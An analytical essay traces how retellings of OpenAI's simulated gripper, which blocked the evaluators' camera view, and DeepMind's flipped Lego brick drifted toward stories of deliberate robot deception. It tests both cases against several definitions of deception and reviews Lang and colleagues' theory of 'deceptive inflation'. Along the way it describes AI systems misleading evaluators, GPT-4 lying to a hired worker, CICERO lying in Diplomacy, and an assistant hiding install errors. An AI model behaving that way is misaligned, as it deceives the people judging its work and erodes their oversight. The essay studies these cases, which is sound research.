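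The paper's conclusion mentions initial experiments "both in simulation and on the physical robot", in which performance and learning speed generally matched, but doesn't identify the tasks. Soon afterwards it reports early results for policies that grasp using raw images, with a success rate of about 80 per cent, without specifying there whether the arm was real.

The flip very likely happened only in simulation. Popov and colleagues never say that it happened on a physical robot. They list it among the problems they met while designing the reward components, and they explain in the appendix that they computed those rewards from the state of the simulation. To compute the same reward for a real arm, they would have needed extra equipment to track the bricks, which they name as a difficulty still to overcome. They also describe training a stacking policy on real robots as something that "may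 soon be feasible".

In the 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues call a walking robot in a later example "a simulated robot", but their account of the Lego task, which appears beside an animation of a robotic arm, mentions only an agent and two blocks. A reader would have to follow the reference to the paper to learn that the arm was simulated.

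## How the two stories changed in retelling

The gripper story is harder to check from the reference in the same 2020 post. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering where it blocked the camera's view of the object. Under the animation, they credit the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which has no grasping task. They don't credit OpenAI's blog post, which has the only first-hand account.

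Jan Leike and Shane Legg, two of the 2020 post's nine authors, had co-written DeepMind's own post about the project in 2017, so the credit wasn't a case of outsiders misreading somebody else's work. It probably reflects researchers' tendency to cite a project's formal paper even when the detail they want appeared only in the announcement. Someone who looks up the paper will learn that the project's robots were simulated, but they won't find the gripper there, so they can't compare "learned to fool" with what OpenAI wrote.

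### Eight texts side by side

At least one of the first news reports left out the gripper. On 13 June 2017, the day OpenAI published its post, The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* described the backflip, performed by "what looks like a bendy lamp post", and included comments from Dario Amodei. It also quoted OpenAI's warning that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition, but ended the quotation just before OpenAI introduces the gripper. The article reported that the robotics tasks were simulated and did not mention a robot tricking anyone.

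Three later texts tell the story. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that have learned to deceive, gives it a paragraph and a picture. *What is specification gaming?*, an undated answer written for AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to AI safety, uses it as an example of human error. The most recent account is in a collection of 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, partly to verify the historical accuracy of such stories.

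The table sets these texts beside the original records. Where a text tells both stories, each has its own row.

| Text | Mentions simulation? | Verb for the agent | Who is misled? | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov and colleagues, April 2017 (brick) | Yes | Flips the brick | Nobody | Their own experiment |
| DeepMind's post, 12 June 2017 | Yes | No gripper in the post | – | Its own project |
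| OpenAI's post, 13 June 2017 (gripper) | Earlier in the post, not in the passage | "trick" | The evaluators | Its own project |
| The Register, 13 June 2017 | Yes | No gripper in the article | – | OpenAI's post and the paper |
| Krakovna and colleagues, April 2020 (gripper) | Only in the image description | "learned to fool" | The human evaluator | The paper |
| Krakovna and colleagues, April 2020 (brick) | No | "flipped over" | Nobody | Popov and colleagues |
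| Park and colleagues, August 2023 (gripper) | Yes | "deceive" | Human reviewers | The paper |
| *What is specification gaming?*, after April 2020 (gripper) | Not for this case | "fools" | The humans | DeepMind's 2020 post |
| Dharna and colleagues, August 2026 (gripper) | No | "deceptively shape" | The person judging | OpenAI's post and the paper |

None of the texts in the table states that a physical robot deliberately deceived people, or that the Lego arm deceived anyone. Their changes do move the gripper story closer to one about a real robot that planned to trick people. The table is a small sample, with one news article and no books or policy reports, so looser versions of either story may well exist elsewhere.

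Wording and citations suggest which version each later account relied on. OpenAI wrote that the robot "positioned" its manipulator. In the DeepMind post, Krakovna and colleagues changed this to "hovering". Park and colleagues also have the hand "hover", and they cite the same paper as the DeepMind post, though that paper doesn't contain the case. They could have chosen the verb independently after watching the animation, and citing that paper is common, but the two together make it fairly likely that they took the story from the DeepMind post or something based on it. *What is specification gaming?* names the DeepMind post and, like it, refers to a single "human evaluator", whereas OpenAI wrote of evaluators. Dharna and colleagues went back to OpenAI's version. Their agent learns to "position" a claw, and they print OpenAI's passage below their own summary.

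### How the simulation dropped out

OpenAI used the word "simulated" earlier in its post but not in the sentences about the gripper, so even a word-for-word copy of those sentences would omit the fact that the gripper was simulated. The earliest retelling in the table to omit this is from 2020. Its main text describes an agent, a camera and an object without indicating that all three were simulated.

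DeepMind's post makes the simulation clear only in its description of the image, which mentions "a simulated robotic hand". Web pages carry such descriptions mainly for people who use screen-reading software, and most other readers never see them. The same description also gives the post's fullest account of the trick, saying that the agent is positioned to trick a person into thinking it is grasping the object. A writer can therefore report that the hand was simulated and still strengthen the suggestion of a motive.

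Krakovna and colleagues do mention simulation elsewhere, when their argument depends on it. They call a walking robot "simulated" when they explain how it exploited a bug in its simulator, and they point out that an agent confined to a simulator can't tamper with its own task specification, whereas an agent in the real world might. The gripper illustrates a problem with human feedback, and probably nobody thought the word "simulated" was needed there because a flat picture can mislead a person in the same way whether it comes from a program or a real camera.

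The omission still changes what a newcomer imagines. Evaluators watching a real arm could presumably have walked around it to check, so a newcomer would conclude that the robot did something clever to fool them. The evaluators actually saw only the clip of a simulated arm, shown from a fixed viewpoint, which is enough to explain their mistake.

Park and colleagues make clear that the robot wasn't real, writing "a simulated robot" in their introduction of the experiment and "a simulated robotic hand" in the picture's caption. Dharna and colleagues, despite their concern for accuracy, don't say it was simulated. They describe "a robotics task" in which a claw hand had to grasp items while a person looked at a screen. The screen hints at a simulation, but people also use screens to watch real robots through a camera.

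### From a rewarded position to an attempt to fool

OpenAI used the verb "trick" and applied it to policies. DeepMind's version is the earliest in the table to say that the agent "learned to fool" someone. The writers may not have intended a difference, but DeepMind's sentence presents fooling the evaluator as what the agent learned and hovering as the means. If the gripper learned by the method in Christiano and colleagues' paper, the policy probably learned instead to put the hand in a particular place, which earned reward because the evaluators were mistaken.

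The later texts suggest in different ways that the model intends to deceive. According to *What is specification gaming?*, the agent "fools the humans", which sounds deliberate and makes the agent responsible. Yet the example is labelled "Human error", and the reason given is that people cannot or do not properly observe the final state. Dharna and colleagues write that optimisation can lead a model to "deceptively shape what that person sees". This still treats training as the cause, but "deceptively" suggests that the model acts with an intention of its own.

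They also change what the evaluator did. In their summary, the person looks at the screen to judge whether the robot is holding the object. In the OpenAI passage they print directly underneath, the person sees two clips and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. Someone comparing clips may prefer a hand near the ball to a hand waving about on the other side of the table, without thinking that either is a grasp. OpenAI's word "trick" implies that somebody was misled at some point, but the yes-or-no version implies that everyone who voted for the blocked view wrongly believed the robot was holding the ball.

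Park and colleagues treat motive most carefully. They put the case in a survey of deception, under the heading "Deceiving the human reviewer", but they note that the behaviour emerged without the AI being "explicitly aware of the human evaluator", and they attribute it to the structure of the training environment rather than to any strategy. They can still call it deception because their definition doesn't require beliefs or goals.

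Even this version goes beyond what OpenAI reported. OpenAI never published what the gripper's policy observed, so the policy's lack of awareness is a reasonable inference from the paper's other robot tasks. Park and colleagues also write that the AI "had never actually touched the ball". OpenAI reported that the arm only appeared to be grasping the object, and it may have touched the ball during training without ever picking it up.

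### The wrong paper, laboratory and year

The mistaken reference to the paper first appears in the 2020 post. Park and colleagues correctly name OpenAI as the laboratory but cite the same wrong paper. They date it 2023 in the main text, the year of a revised version, and 2017 in the picture caption. A reader who notices only the 2023 date could think the experiment was run around the time ChatGPT was becoming famous.

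*What is specification gaming?* leaves out OpenAI. It says that the failure "was observed in DeepMind's blog post on specification gaming". This is true in a narrow sense, because the post includes an animation of the failure, but most people would conclude that DeepMind ran the experiment. The mistake is easy to understand, since OpenAI and DeepMind worked on the method together, the DeepMind post credits a paper with authors from both, and DeepMind is the only laboratory named on the page.

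Naming the wrong laboratory distorts the story less than attributing the wrong motive, but it makes the motive harder to check. Only OpenAI's three sentences show the word "trick" in its original context, so readers who stop at the paper or the DeepMind post will miss it.

Dharna and colleagues avoid the problem by citing both the post and the paper and quoting the post at length. This is the best safeguard in any of the retellings because readers can compare the summary with the original on the same page. The quotation includes the "visual cues" that OpenAI added but omits the explanation that these were thick white lines. The summary also presents grasping as one of the researchers' "chosen domains", which makes it sound like one of the project's main experiments, although OpenAI mentioned it only to illustrate a difficulty.

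### One post, two separate stories

No text in the table merges the two stories, either by having the Lego arm trick its supervisors or by combining the two robots into one machine that pretends to do its job. In the 2020 post, the earliest text to tell both stories, Krakovna and colleagues credit each animation separately and give each failure its own cause. They use the brick to illustrate a badly written reward, and the gripper to illustrate what can go wrong when human feedback replaces the reward formula.

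The DeepMind researchers' post on the brick hardly discusses honesty. It mentions the flip three times, and nobody holds a false belief because of it in any of them. The researchers place the flip at one end of a range of unexpected solutions. At the other end is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, astonishing expert Go players. They treat both as inventive and distinguish them by whether the designers had specified the task correctly, but add that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

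Park and colleagues' section on systems built for a single purpose covers the gripper, bluffing in poker, feints in the computer game StarCraft II, and digital organisms that played dead during a safety test, but it doesn't mention the Lego arm. This is some indirect evidence that researchers don't commonly think of the arm as deceptive, since it would otherwise be an obvious candidate for the list.

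The two stories are more likely to merge when people summarise them. Both cases are specification gaming, and someone who has read about a dozen such cases could easily sum them up as AI systems finding ways to fool their designers. That summary would also cover the brick. The flip may have surprised Popov and colleagues, but that doesn't mean it fooled them, since anyone who looked at the simulated table could see that the brick was upside down and that there was no stack.

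### The nearest thing to a real robot that deceives people

The wording closest to the full legend is spread over two parts of the paper by Dharna and colleagues. In the abstract, they promise examples of AI "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks". They don't say there which of the 26 anecdotes they mean, although the gripper would fit. In robotics, "manipulation" means handling objects, as opposed to walking or flying, and researchers use the word for both simulated and real arms, but a general reader who sees "physical" will probably think of hardware.

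The account of the gripper then doesn't mention a simulation and uses the word "deceptively". Somebody who read the abstract and that sentence, but skipped the quotation, could reasonably conclude that a real robot had set out to deceive its overseers. Dharna and colleagues never claim this, and they go on to call the case a failure in human perception that the model was able to exploit. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that agents that racked up points in the dungeon game NetHack, instead of trying to finish it, "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". A similar sentence about the gripper would have ruled out the reading that the robot meant to deceive anyone.

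A survey can have much the same effect by putting cases next to each other. In the part of their survey that describes the gripper, Park and colleagues write most about CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. They call CICERO "an expert liar" and quote messages in which it promises to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack. In their summary, they write that a range of AI systems have learned how to deceive others. The caveat about the gripper's lack of awareness is in its own paragraph several pages later, and a person who remembers only the summary may imagine the gripper as a robot that deceives people the way CICERO does.

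At least in these texts, readers have to fill in part of the story that a real robot set out to deceive people. The writer omits "simulated" or uses a verb that implies a motive, and the reader imagines a physical robot in a laboratory and assumes it had a plan.

### Is "fool" only shorthand?

The obvious defence of these verbs is that they aren't meant literally. English speakers call pyrite fool's gold and blame a mistaken sighting on a trick of the light, without implying that the mineral or the light intends to deceive anyone. Machine-learning researchers even use "fool" when only a program is misled. Dharna and colleagues quote David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained an agent to play the computer game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever shooting fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber warned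 that such an agent can find a policy that will "fool our dynamics model", meaning the network that predicted what would happen next. "Fool" here means getting a wrong output from the network, which nobody thinks believed anything.

On this reading, "learned to fool the human evaluator" is accurate shorthand for saying that training produced behaviour that the evaluator judged incorrectly. The rest of the 2020 post supports this reading, because it uses the language of purpose throughout. Krakovna and colleagues write that a simulated walker "figured out" how to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, and that the Lego agent flipped the block "to collect the reward". They also state that these failures come from misspecifying the task, not from any flaw in the learning algorithm, which would be an odd way to describe a machine with bad intentions.

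OpenAI, which ran the experiment, used the word "trick" first, and "fool", which appeared in 2020, is a near-synonym. It would therefore be unfair to accuse later writers of inventing the idea that the robot tricked people.

That defence excuses the writers, but it doesn't help the reader much. "Fooling" a network can only mean getting a wrong output from it, because a network has no beliefs. When the one fooled is a person, the word can also mean deliberately changing what they believe, and a newcomer can't tell from the sentence which meaning applies.

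"Trick" is the usual word both for a simulated hand that stops in front of a ball and for cases where the word is much closer to literally true. Park and colleagues write that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, "tricked a real person" into solving a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the person asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given it some hints during the test, but nobody had suggested that it lie, and it came up with the excuse in its own reasoning.

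The wording came from OpenAI, but that doesn't settle whether the verb was a good choice. OpenAI published no evidence about what the policy represented, so the verb isn't evidence that the policy had a motive, and repeating it in later accounts adds no evidence.

Writers sometimes signal that a verb isn't literal. Dharna and colleagues put "Hide" in quotation marks in the heading of an anecdote about a network that learned to store the details of an aerial photograph as a nearly invisible pattern in a map. They did not put them around "deceptively". Quotation marks would have helped a little, but it would help more to say plainly that training rewarded a simulated hand for stopping where evaluators mistook it for a hand grasping a ball, which takes no longer to read than most of the retellings.

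Removing every word like "fool" would go too far. If a writer reported only that the arm failed to pick up the ball, the gripper would sound like any other robot that hadn't finished learning, and readers wouldn't learn that the failure continued because of the evaluators' mistake.

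## Whether either case is deception under the main definitions

Whether "trick" is literally true of the gripper depends mostly on whether deception requires intention, which people who study deception disagree about. The gripper probably fits the two definitions below that don't require intention, but OpenAI published too little to tell whether it fits the two that do. The Lego arm deceives nobody under any of the four.

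### Causing a false belief on purpose

According to the dictionary, to deceive is to cause someone to believe what is false. James Edwin Mahon objects in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) that this covers too much, since even a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as deceiving people. Under the narrower definition he presents as traditional, the deceiver must intentionally cause someone to have a false belief, and must know or believe that it is false.

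The deceiver doesn't have to say anything. Mahon takes an example from Kant in which someone packs a bag as though going on holiday in order to catch a thief. Putting a hand in front of a ball could therefore be a means of deceiving someone, if the other conditions for deception held.

Philosophers disagree most about whether someone can deceive by accident. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that Steffi has deceived Paul inadvertently. Many others hold that she has only misled him, because they use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intention and "deceive" only for doing it on purpose.

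Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's permissive 1977 definition does not require intention, and it also counts preventing someone from acquiring a true belief. The gripper would easily meet it, because an evaluator who pressed "tie" when comparing a real grasp with a blocked view would have failed to learn that only one was a grasp.

Another variant, from Thomas Carson, keeps the intention but relaxes the last condition, so the deceiver only has to lack the belief that the claim is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous, he has deceived her. This change makes sense for people, but a policy that has no beliefs meets the relaxed condition automatically. Whether a machine has deceived someone then depends almost entirely on whether it caused the false belief intentionally.

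### Signals that persist because they mislead

Some harmless hoverflies have the yellow and black stripes of a wasp, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps leave these flies alone. The stripes spread because striped flies survived more often, not because any fly planned to mislead birds.

Heather Roff, in *AI Deception: When Your Artificial Intelligence Learns to Lie* (2020), counts camouflage and mimicry as deception. She quotes Bond and Robinson's 1988 definition, "false communication to the benefit of the communicator". Neither side has to understand what is happening, but the signal has to persist because it misleads. A pebble that looks like a coin doesn't count, even if it misleads people, because its shape doesn't result from their mistake.

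Applied to machines, this gives a functional definition of deception, under which behaviour is deceptive if it produces false beliefs and persists because it produces them, whatever the agent represents or wants. Tomatoes that spread because their colour misleads shoppers would meet this definition. The gripper probably does too, if it learned by the method in Christiano and colleagues' paper.

"Benefit" is an awkward word for a simulated arm, because reward benefits the gripper only in the sense that it makes the rewarded behaviour more common. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a survey of the field, uses a similar term, defining AI deception by the "self-beneficial outcomes" it secures. Roff points out that requiring a benefit may also exclude deception for somebody else's sake. Her example is a robot butler that answers "Very nice" when its owner asks how they look.

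### False beliefs as a means to something else

For Park and colleagues, a system deceives when it systematically induces false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". (The 2024 journal version has "to accomplish" instead of "in the pursuit of", which makes no difference to either robot.) To exclude outputs that are false by accident, they require the false beliefs to be part of a regular pattern that makes sense as a way of promoting some other outcome, often one connected with how the system was trained.

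Park and colleagues' account is close to the biological one, but it depends mainly on whether the behaviour happens regularly and what it promotes, rather than on why the behaviour has lasted.

They also suggest a rule of thumb for judging risk by whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human. This works quite well for a lie in a chat window but not for the gripper, because the answer depends on how much the human is supposed to know. A person who knew where the camera was and held a hand in front of the ball to get credit for a grasp would be cheating. But nobody would call a person a cheat for sitting in a windowless room and pushing a lever in whatever direction made a bell ring most often, without knowing that the lever moved a hand in front of a ball in the same way.

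### Testing for intention from behaviour alone

Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli tried to make the philosophical definition precise enough for a computer to check, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the result. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

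1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

The definitions of "believe" and "intentionally" refer only to behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, which means roughly that it would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

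Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller, who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, either defends or retreats. A second player sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The second player wants to attack only a weak signaller.

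The second player does best to attack only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 point if it honestly retreats and is attacked, and 2 if it defends and is left alone, so it defends. If the second player never attacked, retreating would earn 3 points and defending only 2, so the weak signaller would retreat. This shows that it defends in order to prevent the attack, which satisfies the first condition. The second player wrongly believes that the signaller is strong, since it acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is strong.

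For the gripper, S is the policy, T is the evaluator, T's decision is the vote, and φ is "the hand is holding the ball". The first condition is the hardest to assess. If somebody froze the trained network and guaranteed it favourable votes, the hand would still go to the same place, but this proves little because a frozen network can't change its policy. Sahbane and colleagues treat an agent as something that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Here, only the policy together with its training algorithm clearly adapts.

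Even then, the result depends on when the votes become guaranteed. If evaluators approved of every clip equally from the start, the reward model would learn no difference between clips, and blocking the view would score no higher than waving the gripper about. By that test, the system blocks the view to get the votes. But if the votes were guaranteed only after the reward model had learned to reward blocking, blocking would still score highly and the algorithm would continue to favour it, so getting the votes would not be the system's aim. The second version seems closer to how the method works. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the training algorithm looks for behaviour that the current reward model scores highly, without calculating how a clip will affect later votes.

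The first version also has the odd consequence that an honest grasp would count as intentionally causing the vote, because it too earns reward through the evaluator's approval. Sahbane and colleagues ran into a similar problem with one of their remedies for deception, which removes the signaller's ability to influence the other player during training. It worked in the war game, but in a second game, where influencing the other player was the only way to score, the signaller learned nothing. The gripper's case is like the second game. People's choices were its only source of information about the task, so influencing the evaluator can't be what is wrong with its behaviour.

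### The definitions applied to both robots

The table breaks each definition into its conditions. "Undecided" means that OpenAI published too little to tell.

| Definition | Condition | Gripper | Lego brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical (traditional version) | Someone acquires a false belief | Probably met | Fails: no evaluator |
| | The agent causes it intentionally | Undecided | Fails |
| | The agent knows or believes that it is false | Undecided | Fails |
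| Biological | Something misleads a receiver | Probably met | Fails |
| | The behaviour persists because of this | Probably met, by inference from the training method | Fails: it persisted because of a formula |
| Systematic inducement | The behaviour induces false beliefs | Probably met | Fails |
| | It does so systematically | Probably met, though OpenAI shows one example | Fails |
| | It does so in pursuit of something other than truth | Met: training pursued reward | Fails: reward was the aim, but false beliefs were no part of getting it |
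| Formal | The agent intentionally causes another agent's decision | Undecided for the trained policy | Fails: nobody's decision was involved |
| | The other agent has a false belief | Probably met | Fails |
| | The first agent does not believe the same thing | Probably met, but trivially | Does not arise |

The people judging OpenAI's gripper probably held a false belief, but they may have voted for clips in which their view was blocked without thinking the gripper had grasped the object. OpenAI added white lines to help them judge depth, which suggests that some of them had misjudged it.

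One argument for calling the brick case deception is that Popov and colleagues may have seen the score rise before they watched a video, and believed for a while that the arm was grasping the brick. They don't mention this. The arm earned the same reward whatever they believed, so any such mistake couldn't have been the reason it kept flipping the brick.

The other way is to treat the reward formula as the victim. Biologists don't require the bird to understand much, and the formula did reward the arm as though it had grasped the brick. But the formula measured the height of one point on the brick, and that point really was high enough, so the formula worked as programmed. The programmers had falsely assumed, before the arm moved, that a high reading meant a grasp. A fixed formula also isn't an agent in Sahbane and colleagues' sense, because it never adapts.

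### Is "deceptive" the right word for the gripper?

The best reason to call the gripper deceptive is that the evaluators' false impression explains its behaviour. If they had seen the gap between the hand and the ball, blocking their view would presumably have had no advantage. OpenAI's remedy fits this explanation, since it changed what people could see and not the learning algorithm. A clearer view would not have prevented the flipped brick. Calling the gripper deceptive therefore marks a real difference between the two cases and helps identify the right fix.

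The harm doesn't depend on whether the arm has a mind either. A factory manager who bought the arm after watching the video would own an arm that can't pick anything up, regardless of what it represented internally. Park and colleagues say more generally that debates about definitions will be little comfort if AI systems systematically spread false beliefs.

However, the policy received only numbers from a reward model, never the evaluators' votes. Suppose an engineer calibrating a camera had written a formula that rewarded the arm for holding its hand five centimetres south of the ball. The same training algorithm could have produced an identical network without any evaluators. It would be odd to call one copy deceptive and the other not, if the word is supposed to describe the robot. The flipped brick also came from much the same process. The arm found an easy movement, the movement earned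 more reward than it should have, and training reinforced it, but nobody was misled in that case. The evaluators' mistake explains why the gripper's reward was wrong, but it isn't evidence that the gripper itself was special.

Defenders of the word can reply that identical things often deserve different names because of their origins. A perfect forgery, for example, may be physically the same as a genuine banknote. They can also reply that an accident is no longer a mere accident once it is rewarded. If Steffi earned a fee for every person in the audience, and each week repeated whichever wording had filled the most seats, her notices might become very misleading without her ever thinking about why they worked, and "inadvertent" would be a poor description of the result.

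But a forgery is made by someone who means to deceive. Roff notes that one could attribute AI deception to a person who uses the system as a tool, but nobody used the gripper that way, because OpenAI wanted its evaluators to see correctly. The word "deception" may also lead readers to expect the gripper to look for a new trick once the white lines are there, as they would expect of a dishonest car dealer caught winding back odometers. Nothing OpenAI published suggests that the trained policy would do this.

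If the evaluators have another blind spot and keep voting, further training could well find it. It is therefore reasonable to expect another trick from the whole training process, but no evidence supports expecting one from the trained policy alone. Separating the process from the policy seems the most useful way to divide the question. There is fairly good evidence that training favoured a movement because it misled the evaluators, which is a claim about functional deception, but "the robot deceived the evaluators" sounds like a claim about the robot, and hardly any evidence supports that. The word "misled" would be accurate on either view, and most philosophers who think deception requires intention would accept it.

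### Water birds and other anecdotes

Researchers have read too much into clever behaviour before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of AI "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with people's, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. People were thrilled, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce such a combination by chance.

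The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who started out as an enthusiast, recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, then counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory, and uses words such as "pretend" that imply a mind. One of their examples is the test in which GPT-4 lied to get a CAPTCHA solved. Retellings often omit that the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and did the web browsing. Park and colleagues take the lie as evidence that GPT-4 had a goal.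 Summerfield and colleagues answer that the prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell what hints the model had received.

Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of a chess study applies even more closely to the gripper. The study's definition of hacking included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. The critics point out that the model might also have played a bad move. Similarly, an arm with its hand in front of a ball might simply be bad at grasping, and a miss in that direction happens to look like success.

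They are writing about language models and don't discuss the gripper. They don't reject functional explanations, and they accept that a researcher could reasonably use mental words for behaviour that resembles a mental state. But they ask for the simpler explanation where one is available, and the gripper has one, which is that training reinforced a position. Their objection to anecdotes also applies to claims of functional deception, because three sentences and an animation are thin evidence for those too.

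### Tests that would separate the views

OpenAI reports none of the following tests for the gripper, although a simulator would have made most of them cheap.

A good first test, following Terrace's method, would be to run the trained policy a hundred times and record where the hand stops. If the arm is just clumsy, it should miss on all sides of the ball. If every horizontal direction were equally likely, only about one miss in twelve would fall within 15 degrees of the line from the ball to the camera. If 80 out of 100 did, clumsiness would be a poor explanation. The experimenters would also need a control, because the arm's joints might make that side easier to reach. They could train a second arm with evaluators who watched from the side. If its misses clustered towards the side camera instead, the evaluators' view must have shaped the behaviour. That would be evidence of functional deception,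 but not of intention.

Moving the camera without retraining would show whether the hand moves to block the new view. If it didn't, that wouldn't rule out deception, because a human cheat who didn't know the camera had moved would also keep blocking the old view.

To get around that, the experimenters could give the policy an input that indicates which of two camera views the evaluator will see, train the arm, and then switch the input without changing anything else in the room. The policy might still have memorised one hand position for each camera, so they should also try a camera position that never occurred in training. If the hand blocked the new camera's view of the ball, that would suggest the policy had learned something general about what is hidden from a given viewpoint.

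Researchers could add a "nobody is watching" setting in which the simulator rewards the arm for actually lifting the ball. If the arm learned to block the view when watched and grasp the ball when unwatched, its behavior would be much harder to describe without the word "deceive". But because this would be a new policy, it could only show what this kind of training can produce, not what was in the network that OpenAI trained in 2017.

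How convincing these results would be depends partly on one's theory of mind. In their appendix, Park and colleagues describe philosophers who hold that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For these philosophers, the camera tests could be enough. Others, such as Jerry Fodor, require internal states that represent the world and cause the behaviour, so somebody would have to search the network for such states.

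The usual tool for that is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity, in this case whether the ball is hidden from the evaluator. But a successful probe could easily mislead people, because with a fixed camera the positions of the hand and the ball determine whether the ball is hidden, and the policy probably receives both as inputs. Summerfield and colleagues make a related point about models that can distinguish test transcripts from ordinary conversations. They compare these models to an image classifier, which can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without representing whether its own computer is indoors.

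The experimenters would therefore have to alter the activity the probe identified and see whether the hand moved. They should also train a second gripper with the engineer's formula, which rewards placing the hand in the same spot in front of the ball but involves no evaluator. If the same internal pattern appeared in the second gripper and controlled its hand in the same way, there would be no reason to call it a representation of what an evaluator sees.

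## Theory and experiments on evaluators who cannot see everything

Nobody outside OpenAI can run those tests on the original gripper, but researchers have since studied the more general problem of training an agent on feedback from a person who sees only part of what it did. They call this partial observability. *When your AIs deceive you*, a 2024 paper by Leon Lang and five colleagues, presents a theory of it and briefly mentions the gripper as an earlier case of evaluators misreading a simulated hand.

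### Learning what looks good

In the theory, the true value of an attempt at a task depends on everything that happened. The evaluator sees only observations, such as pictures from one camera, and different attempts can produce the same pictures. From the pictures the evaluator forms a belief, perhaps that there is an 80 per cent chance that the hand is holding the ball. The evaluator then compares clips by their expected value under that belief, using much the same formula as Christiano and colleagues.

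The training system does not account for this belief and treats each vote as a judgement of what really happened. With unlimited votes, it therefore learns how good each attempt looks to the evaluator, and the policy that scores best is the one whose attempts look best on average.

Lang and colleagues call a policy's true average value J and its apparent average value J_obs. They also measure two errors. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which attempts look better than they are, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which they look worse. It follows that

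J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

They define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best. In "deceptive inflation", the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. In "overjustification", the policy has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, so it corrects an unflattering impression but performs worse. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with a supervisor and spends it all reviewing last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to plan what to do next.

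The main theorem is that the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. By the equation, this combination is possible only if the best-looking policy has a larger E⁺ or a smaller E⁻.

In two of the paper's examples, the behavior that gets rewarded depends on what the evaluator believes about gaps in a log. In the first, an AI assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention part of the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether that part failed silently or the assistant never attempted it. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will reward the assistant for hiding errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves no message, and an evaluator who is too suspicious of silence will reward the assistant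 for printing a long, unwanted log.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that votes are unlimited, that training has fully optimised the policy, and that the evaluator's choices follow the formula. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best policy.

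The work by Lang and colleagues doesn't show intention either. They base "deceptive" on Park and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require intention, and a policy in their model can meet it with only a reward that reflects the evaluator's mistakes.

### Two cameras and some invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to the gripper. Suppose the arm can either try to grasp the ball, which works 40 per cent of the time and is an obvious miss otherwise, or put its hand in front of the ball, which looks like a grasp 90 per cent of the time. Grasping the ball is worth 1, anything else 0, and the evaluator believes what the picture seems to show.

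| Behaviour | Really holds the ball | Looks like a grasp with one camera | Looks like a grasp with two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to grasp | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| Blocking the view | 0% | 90% | 4.5% |

With one camera, blocking has a true value of 0 and an apparent value of 0.9, while grasping has a true and an apparent value of 0.4. Training favours blocking, although all of its apparent value is overestimation. If the evaluator compares one random clip of each behaviour and presses "tie" when they look alike, blocking wins 54 per cent of the comparisons, grasping wins 4 per cent, and the rest are ties. If each tie counts as half a vote for each behaviour, blocking gets 75 per cent of the votes.

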